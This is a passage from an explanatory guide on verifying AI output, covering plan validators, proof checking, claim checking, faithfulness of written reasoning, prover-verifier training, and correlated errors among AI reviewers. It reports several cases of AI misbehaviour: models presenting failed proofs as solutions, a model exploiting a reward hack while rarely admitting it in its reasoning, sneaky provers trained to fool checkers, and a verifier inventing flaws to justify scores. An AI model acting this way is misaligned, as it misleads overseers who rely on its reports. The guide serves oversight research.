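3. A controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when every critic that enforces a hard requirement accepts the plan, or when the rounds run out.

An objection to a plan can be as brief as "try again" or can list every fault. People help write the description of the world once and clarify the goal for each problem, but they take no part in the repeated checking and revising, because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning without noticing.

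When Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on its own, only about 12% of its plans were valid. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, success reached 82% in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, and 70% in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It reached only about 10% in a version of Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. Even there, any plan that VAL accepted was valid in the world as described in PDDL.

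Critics can also do ordinary bookkeeping. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 180 requests for travel itineraries. One critic compared the cost of the trip with the budget, while others checked room types or looked for repeated restaurants. GPT-4 Turbo alone met all the constraints in 4.4% of cases, compared with 20.6% when it had the critics. Because the critics were based on the benchmark's own constraints, most of the remaining failures were probably plans that the model could not repair in ten rounds. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote code for many of the critics, which was usable after people made small corrections.

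Some language models can now plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234 within 30 minutes per task on far cheaper hardware. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings.

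Even better planners still need a validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without a validator a user could not easily tell which. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, too many for most people to check by eye. Travel planning also remains difficult when the constraints interact. The trips in *WorldTravel* (2026) have more than 15 linked constraints on average, and GPT-5.2 produced a feasible plan for about a third of them even when given all the information as text.

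Language models have also become better at checking plans, at least when they work the way VAL does. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro check and revise its own Blocksworld plans. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the checker. The prompt told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state, and a person checking a plan by hand could use the same three steps. In a separate comparison on harder problems, this prompt raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%, while a looser one that omitted the rules and asked the model to reason through the plan raised it only to 57.5%. Most of the remaining errors were false acceptances.

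Translating a plan into a formal model before checking it doesn't necessarily help. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked GPT-5 whether plans written in ordinary language were valid, and it was right 99.6% of the time. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan for a formal checking tool, 6.9% of the translations were unusable and the verdicts on the rest were 95.9% accurate. The tool checks only the translation, and some translations passed without fully matching the original plan. Formal statements in mathematics present the same difficulty.

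Checking single steps is also easier for models than judging which situations could ever be reached. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on validating plans and predicting the effects of actions, but hardly improved them on judging reachability.

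Asking for a whole plan before anything happens can also help a model complete more tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let models act one step at a time in a simulated world, where an action with an unmet precondition ended the run. GPT-4o completed at most 40% of the possible tasks this way, compared with 78% when it wrote the full plan first. The agents could check the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. The researchers recommend adding a validator to block invalid actions before they are carried out, but did not test whether the agents would then recover.

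### When nobody can describe the world in full

Suppose the payroll officer's firm wants to move its records to a new server, and an AI system writes a 30-step plan. No PDDL file describes everything that a database, a network and 300 employees might do. She can still apply the logic from the robot example by asking, for each step, what must be true before it starts and which earlier step makes it true. If step 14 loads the employee table, an earlier step must have created a place for it.

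Tracing inputs this way also catches faults that can't be seen by looking at one step alone. *GNNVerifier* (2026) gives the example of a plan that mixes up two image files, sending a poster to the tool meant for a chart and the chart to the tool meant for the poster. Each step looks reasonable until someone follows a file from where the plan creates it to where the plan uses it.

Some preconditions will be assumptions about the world, such as "the new server runs the same database version" or "nobody enters timesheets during the copy". She can ask the AI system to list them all, with a way to test each. She can check the first with one command and the second with an email to the staff. The list will leave out any assumptions the system missed. *VerifyLLM* (2025) found that robot plans from very small language models omitted 10 or 11 necessary actions on average, including safety checks and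 preparation. Large models surely omit fewer, but omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to object to. Showing the plan to people with different concerns helps. Kambhampati and colleagues point to NASA mission planning, where each reviewer can at best certify having "no objection" from their own point of view.

Checking a plan's sums takes very little expertise. If the firm has 4 terabytes of records and a connection that sends 100 megabits per second, the copy takes 320,000 seconds, or about 89 hours. A plan that allows from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday leaves only 62 hours. As with the Beagle 2 battery, she should check the worst moment as well as the total. There may be enough storage before and after the move but not during it, when the old and new copies both exist. The results can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, and the connection may be slower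 than the speed stated in the contract.

She should also mark every step that nobody can undo, such as wiping the old server, and ask whether it can come later or follow a further check. Some of these steps are harder to spot, such as the new server emailing payslips, which can't be recalled by restoring the old server.

### Dry runs, simulations and stages

In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A dry run of "delete everything that starts with 2019" might reveal that the command would also delete a folder named "2019–2026 contracts". But dry runs work poorly when a step depends on the result of an earlier one. If step 11 only simulates creating a table, step 12 has no table to read.

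A rehearsal on a copy of the system solves that problem, because every step really happens. It can still miss faults that appear only with the full volume of data or with 300 people logging in at once.

If the real system can't be copied, the plan can be tested in a simulation. As Kambhampati and colleagues point out, somebody has to write the simulator, and it can contain the same mistake as the plan. If both are based on the false assumption that the old server is idle at weekends, the plan will succeed in every simulated run.

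She can then carry out the plan in stages, writing down before each stage what she expects to see and what result would make her stop. If she sees the result first, she can easily explain away a small discrepancy. "The new server will respond" is a weak prediction, because it would probably come true even if the payroll figures were wrong. A much better one is "Pay for these ten employees will match the old system to the cent."

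Starting with a small group limits the damage if the plan is wrong, but a small group may not reveal the fault. If the migration would corrupt the records of nine of the 300 employees, a random group of ten will include none of those nine about 73% of the time, while a random group of 100 will miss them all about 2% of the time. Choosing people with unusual records, such as those who changed contracts mid-year, would reveal many faults sooner than choosing at random.

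Rollback means returning to the state before the plan began, or before its latest stage. The plan should specify the last point at which rollback is possible, and somebody should test it beforehand, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. Rollback also loses any changes made since the earlier state. If employees enter 200 timesheets on the new server on Monday and the firm returns to the old server on Tuesday, those timesheets will be missing from the old server unless the plan includes copying them over.

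### Plans whose results arrive late

Doing the migration in stages works because a wrong payslip shows up within days. A research programme may take months to give a result, so a funder has to rely more on judging the plan in advance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model judge lists a research plan's weaknesses and then checks the plan against specific requirements. A plan can meet all of those requirements and still test an idea that doesn't work.

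Expert judgement in advance can also mislead. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea, 24 of them from a language model and 19 from human experts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the scores that reviewers gave for expected effectiveness beforehand and for effectiveness afterwards:

| | Before | After |
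|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The study shows that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas were worse, because the difference between the groups after execution was not statistically significant. The overrating was found only after around 100 hours of work on each project.

Language models can predict the results of research ideas slightly better than chance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a system picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time, in a test on 35 ideas that researchers had implemented. That is too unreliable for accepting a plan, but it may be useful for deciding what to try first. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) proposes using forecasts this way.

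Policies can take even longer to show results. Suppose a retailer with 40 shops adopts an AI system's plan to reduce staff turnover by scheduling shifts differently, and introduces it in four more shops each month. If turnover takes a year to respond, all 40 shops will have the new schedule before the first result arrives, so introducing it in stages won't protect any of them from a bad plan. The retailer could stop after four shops and wait a year, or watch for an earlier sign, such as fewer requests to swap shifts, though requests might fall without anybody staying longer.

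Keeping ten randomly chosen shops on the old schedule would at least help the retailer distinguish the plan's effect from that of a change in the local job market. Without that comparison, the retailer might credit the plan for a drop in turnover that had other causes.

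## How can reasoning written in ordinary language be checked?

A retailer may not be able to wait a year to see whether an AI system's new shift schedule reduces staff turnover, but it can still examine the reasons the system gave for the schedule. Those reasons are written in ordinary language, as are most business advice and most mathematical proofs. No proof kernel or plan validator can check them directly, so a person or a model has to read them and judge whether the reasoning is sound.

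The reader can compare the conclusion with a known answer, if there is one, or check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. These checks can give different results. Take this argument:

1. Every prime number greater than 2 is odd.
2. 17 is odd.
3. Therefore, 17 is prime.

Line 3 doesn't follow from lines 1 and 2, but all three lines are true, so anyone who compares the conclusion with a list of primes will mark the argument right. If 15 replaces 17, the first two lines are still true and the conclusion is false. A checker can test many arguments this way, by keeping the form, changing the subject, and looking for a case with true premises and a false conclusion.

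The bad step does no harm to someone who only wanted to know about 17, but it will mislead anyone who applies the same reasoning to 15. A proof usually has no separate answer to compare, because the problem already states the conclusion, and advice rarely has one either.

### From grading answers to grading steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to score solutions to mathematics problems. In outcome supervision, the model learns only from whether the final answer was right, while in process supervision it learns from a label on each step. People labelled about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each.

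The step-trained model gave each solution a score equal to the product of its steps' estimated chances of being right. A solution with 20 steps, each at 98%, would score only 67%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solution it ranked highest out of 100 had the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained model. The two models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions. One reason is that training on answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The final comparison also graded the chosen solutions by their answers alone, so it too could give credit for bad reasoning.

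Two years later, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven models write full proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded each problem. The best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points (30%), and seven scored below 5%. At the time, leading models were matching top students in contests that ask only for a number. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as solutions, sometimes by calling a crucial step "trivial".

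Those scores are long out of date. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. But the wrong proofs that AI systems still produce can be convincing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes another system that entered the same contest. Two AI-based evaluations each gave it about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The difference came from two flawed proofs, to which the official graders gave one point each.

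### Finding the first error

Researchers often test checkers on finding the first wrong step, since an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The checker reads a proof in numbered steps and either accepts it or names the first bad step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested this on 350 olympiad-style proofs that experts had labelled. Their method has four stages:

1. A model splits each step into smaller moves. For each move, it records what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown.
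2. It looks for suspicious moves, giving priority to the earliest, and writes each one as a separate claim.
3. It translates the claim into Lean and checks that the translation still means the same thing. (Plain arithmetic goes to a calculation program instead.)
4. A proving program tries to prove the claim or, if the claim looks false, to refute it.

| GPT-5.4 | Found the exact first error, or correctly found none | Correctly judged the proof right or wrong |
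|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| With the full method | 81.4% | 93.7% |
| Without splitting steps into moves | 60.9% | 72.3% |
| With looser checks on the translations | 70.9% | 86.3% |

Careless use of Lean gave worse results than asking the model directly. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c does not show that either step is valid. A Lean translation that changes the claim is just as misleading. GPT-4o, an older model, wrote all 350 proofs, and errors by current models may be harder to find.

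*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 proofs that Claude models had written, half of them labelled as incorrect. A model got credit for a proof only if it labelled every step correctly. Claude Opus 5 did so for 80.3% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol for 75.3%.

The labels are imperfect. The model that wrote each proof paired every sentence with a line of Lean, and the first line to fail marked the first wrong sentence. A second model filtered out cases where only the Lean was faulty, but it missed some. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used an AI judge to audit 60 supposed errors of the two most common mathematical types, it rated 26 of the steps as sound. The four commercial models in the test all mislabelled the same 26 proofs, and the benchmark's labels may be wrong for some of them.

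A later error can matter more than the first. A proof may contain a slip in notation on page one and a fatal gap on page three, so a checker who stops at the slip learns little about whether the theorem holds. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts therefore read 888 model-written proofs to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones.

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on a wrong or incomplete reason. It also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

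Experts don't fully agree on such matters either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts used a scale from 0 to 7 to mark 48 solutions with planted errors. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a later round of olympiad grading, found that small wording problems in the marking schemes caused much of the disagreement between human and AI graders.

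The same difficulty affects research mathematics. According to Scientific American, experts who spent two days at Harvard in 2026 refereeing AI-written proofs counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to patch. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. It helps to decide before reading whether a missing justification counts as an error.

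### Splitting an argument into parts

Breaking an argument into parts helps a checker even when nobody can translate the argument into Lean. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as short modules in ordinary language, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The checker examines one module at a time, assuming that any others that module relies on are correct. No module may rely on itself, directly or through other modules, because that would make the argument circular.

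In one olympiad solution, an early module established that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later module used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} shows the mistake, since it meets the first condition but not the second. Someone reading a long proof could easily miss the change in wording, which is much easier to see when the earlier conclusion is next to the step that uses it.

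Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI-written research proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors in a single run with the method and 54% without it. About the same share of its objections matched a real error, 77% with the method and 76% without it. The test was small, but the method also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes. On those papers, a smaller model still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts. The rewriting can also introduce errors. If the model fills a gap while rewriting without noting it, the checker will approve an argument that the original proof didn't contain.

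### Checking claims against their sources

Reasoning in which every step is valid can still reach a false conclusion if it relies on a false claim. To check the facts, a reader can split the text into individual claims and compare each with the passage that is supposed to support it.

Suppose an AI system tells the retailer, "A 2019 study of 1,200 warehouse workers found that letting staff choose their shifts cuts turnover by 20%, so the shops should do the same." That sentence contains at least five claims. With an invented study, the comparison might look like this:

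| Claim | What the study contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The study exists and dates from 2019 | The same title and date | Supported |
| It covered 1,200 warehouse workers | 1,200 workers at two warehouses | Supported |
| Turnover was 20% lower | 20% a year for those who chose their shifts, 25% for the rest | Supported, though the difference is five percentage points |
| Choosing shifts caused the difference | Only workers with two years' service could choose | Not supported |
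| The same would happen in shops | Nothing about shops | Not supported |

Long-serving workers tend to leave less often anyway, so the study doesn't show that choosing shifts made any difference. A reader who checked only the title and the numbers would have found no errors. The errors are in the words "cuts" and "so", which add claims about cause and about shops that the cited study doesn't cover.

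A real citation can fail to support its claim in other ways. The source may mention the claim only to reject it, or repeat a figure from an older work that didn't measure it. In mathematics, a cited theorem may require a condition that the proof hasn't established. For example, a theorem about finite groups can't justify a step about an infinite group. For research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues told the checking model to look up cited definitions and confirm that the proof used each cited result correctly.

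Invented sources, which have embarrassed lawyers in court, are easier to catch because a search for the work finds nothing. Petrov and colleagues list them among the most frequent and concerning mistakes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's olympiad proofs. If the search does find the work, the checker still has to read the cited passage, and a claim without a citation still needs a source.

### Does the stated reasoning show why the model answered?

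Whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it or how. If an AI system recommends a supplier as the cheapest, the buyer can compare the prices without knowing how the system works.

Now suppose the buyer wants to let the system choose suppliers in future. The buyer then needs to know whether price determined the choice, or whether the system picked the first name on the list, which happened to be the cheapest. For this, the stated reasoning must be faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Whether the steps are faithful is a separate question from whether they form a valid argument.

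Researchers can't easily observe a model's actual reasoning, so they test indirectly whether its written reasoning is faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

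The same researchers trained a model in six settings where a planted hint led to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to use the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Reading the reasoning would usually not have revealed that the model was exploiting the reward.

But these hints were easy to use without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR repeated the experiment with hints that required a complicated calculation. The models needed to write out their reasoning to do the calculation, and that reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about work that a model can't do without it than about simple influences, such as a preference for the first name on a list.

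A checker can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that tested Claude models this way, by cutting their reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a mistake inserted into a crucial step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Results vary with the model and the task, so one good result doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful in general.

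Training a model to give more informative explanations doesn't necessarily make them faithful. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), cited by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, trained models to write explanations that conveyed a checker's verdict, such as whether Lean had accepted a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict correctly without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

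Reasoning is legible if it is clear and easy to check. Training a model only to get right answers does not reward legibility and can reduce it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect on grade-school mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model heavily trained for correctness as when judging those from a less heavily trained one.

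To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model as a checker, along with a larger model that took one of two roles. The larger model earned reward for solutions that the checker accepted, which had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. Each round of training taught the checker to recognise the latest sneaky solutions, then taught the larger model to write new ones.

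During training, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the checker became harder to fool. People who took no part in the training also got better at judging the helpful solutions when short of time. The small checker had apparently rewarded some of the same features that help human readers.

People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though. A model that has learned what convinces a checker can also make wrong solutions convincing, so a clear and persuasive solution isn't necessarily correct. The training helps only if people use the helpful model or have a checker that has learned to detect the sneaky solutions.

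Models trained for legibility were also somewhat less accurate than models trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes having a separate model justify the answers to avoid this loss. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write proofs directly in their modular format, which would avoid the risk of an unfaithful rewrite. They haven't tested whether this would reduce accuracy.

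### Questions whose answer nobody knows

Sometimes a reader can't check either the answer or the steps. If an AI system tells a retailer there is a 70% chance that a competitor will open a shop nearby within two years, the retailer has no correct answer to compare it with, and the system may give no reasons worth examining. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) propose asking related questions and testing whether the answers are consistent with each other.

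The simplest check is to ask the same question in different words, since a change of wording shouldn't change the answer. Another is to ask for the probability of the opposite. Suppose the system gives 70% for "a competitor will open a shop nearby within two years" and 40% for "no competitor will open a shop nearby within two years". Exactly one of these must happen, so the correct probabilities add up to 100%, but the system's add up to 110%. The two errors therefore total at least ten percentage points, so at least one answer is off by five points or more. The checker can be sure of this without knowing either correct probability.

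Other rules connect different events. A competitor can't be more likely to open a shop and offer free delivery than to open a shop at all. The chance of an opening within three years can't be lower than the chance within two. Related questions should go into separate conversations, because a system that can see its earlier answer may adjust the next one to match.

Fluri and colleagues found AI failures in three areas where correct answers are hard to establish. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible because a record changes only when somebody beats it. In a test of legal judgments, an AI system set bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

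A failed check suggests that something is wrong, but doesn't show which answer to reject. It can also be a false alarm if the rule doesn't quite apply. For example, a shop's chances of making a profit and making a loss needn't add up to 100%, because it might break even.

Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will pass any test that compares its answers to paraphrased or opposite questions. A system that passes every check may also be wrong throughout. If it has the wrong opening date for a new road, its forecasts about nearby shops may all be consistent with each other and still be too high.

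## Can another AI do the checking?

Many people use one AI system to check another's work, often for a few cents. The payroll officer who can't follow 500 lines of code can give another model the code and the overtime policy and ask whether they match. AI reviewers find many real errors this way, but in tests they have also approved a large share of wrong outputs. Adding a second AI reviewer has helped less than one might expect, because it tends to miss the same errors as the first.

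### Ways to use a model as a checker

The simplest AI check is to ask the model that produced an answer to score it, but this usually adds little. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by a model from another family tends to help more. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own.

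Self-review can still help a producer that did little checking the first time. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite results. This is probably because one of them had already checked its draft thoroughly, so the review had little to add. A reviewer that may edit the code can also break it, for example by tidying a delicate boundary case that was already correct.

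A separate judge is a general-purpose model that receives the output and instructions for assessing it. Judges can do badly on finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that models asked whether an implementation was correct were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Hidden tests based on ones the projects' developers wrote determined which implementations were correct, though Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programming requests. Both researchers work at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, which made four of the ten models in the study's main experiment.

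In that experiment, coding agents worked through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they were told from outside that a request had failed the hidden tests, but not what was wrong, and had one chance to repair it. The agents could fix some of their mistakes once they knew a request had failed, but they rarely discovered the failure themselves.

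A trained verifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score answers. Lightman and colleagues, for example, trained one to score the steps in mathematics solutions. A trained verifier can use less compute than a large judge. But if developers then train a producer to get high scores from it, the producer may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses.

An AI critic writes objections for a person to assess. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example. To train it, contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it. In OpenAI's own tests, the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Current models are far stronger, but someone still has to separate their valid objections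 from the mistaken ones.

A second verifier can do some of that sorting. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model that writes and checks proofs. The first verifier read a proof, listed its flaws and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Training rewarded scores that matched experts' scores, so the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score and inventing a flaw to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real and supported the score, and made the second verifier's verdict part of the first one's reward.

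The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second verifier assigned these quality ratings, and the first had just been trained to satisfy it, so some of the improvement may come from criticisms that only look right to the second verifier.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses 20% of the errors that the first missed, so 4% of all errors get through. If they tend to miss the same errors, and the second misses 80% of those the first missed, 16% get through.

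The difference depends on how correlated the misses are. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's miss says nothing about the other's, and for two equally accurate checkers, a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same errors. If each misses a share p of errors and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 20% and r = 0.75, this gives 4% + 12%, or the 16% in the example. Here are some other values:

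| Each checker misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 16.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

The formula is a special case of one in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers had 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims, using labels from existing datasets. They read each model's verdict from its text output, and they also used a simple classifier called a probe to read a verdict from its internal activations.

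A more accurate checker is usually a better choice than one that is merely from a different company or model family, though people often recommend the latter. With one type of probe, using a checker from a different company or family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the table, the same drop in correlation removes less than two percentage points of shared misses, while halving each checker's miss rate removes more than five, which may explain why the effect is so small.

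Agreement between two models can therefore be weak evidence. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false. Gorbett and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, so current models used normally may do better.

They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by extending the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues to pairs of models. For example, a checker can ask both models whether "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is true and, separately, whether "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" is true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

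Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

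9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the first dataset, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Kohli works at Apple, which had no model on the panel.

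Different brand names don't guarantee different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong.

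Combining answers cannot help when every answer is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes this point with 67 models. If all of them fail on 5% of questions, neither a vote among them nor a rule for picking the best one can be right more than 95% of the time. In open-ended mathematics and coding, all the models failed together several times more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

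Still, a different reviewer sometimes finds errors the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

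The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the apparent benefit of variety may only reflect that GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model also from another company, scored no higher than same-model review.

The data also have problems. Song, the only author, excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them. Song could not verify the remaining records of same-model reviews. A program matched findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

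### Retrying until something passes

An AI checker makes it easy to reject an answer and ask for another. Suppose a producer is right 10% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and pass. The other 900 are wrong, and 45 of them pass. So about 69% (100/145) of the answers that pass are right.

More retries make it more likely that an answer eventually passes, but they don't make that answer more likely to be right. Each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and passing and a 4.5% chance of being wrong and passing, so about 69% of passing answers are right, however many attempts came before. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first try would be more accurate than this system, even if the system could retry forever.

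The real result is often worse, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the producer is right 20% of the time on half of the tasks and never right on the other half, which still averages 10%. If it gets one attempt at each task, 69% of the answers that pass are right. If it retries until every task has an answer that passes, 83% of the final answers are right on the easier tasks and none are right on the impossible ones, so the overall figure falls to 42%.

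*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in short programming problems. A benchmark's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

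They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even ignoring the computing time they took. When a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The models are old, but the calculation applies to any producer whose checker sometimes passes wrong answers. Retrying with a sound proof checker may waste computing time, but it does not increase the risk of accepting a false theorem.

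Each new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to get past an AI reviewer, so a team that uses one can cap the number of attempts and record how many each answer needed. An answer that passed on its fortieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

AI reviewers are most useful for catching errors that ordinary tests miss. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* with 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct according to the stronger tests of *SWE-ABS* and some later corrections.

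Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project's code and run tests they wrote themselves, but they could not access the internet or see the official fix.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
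| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |

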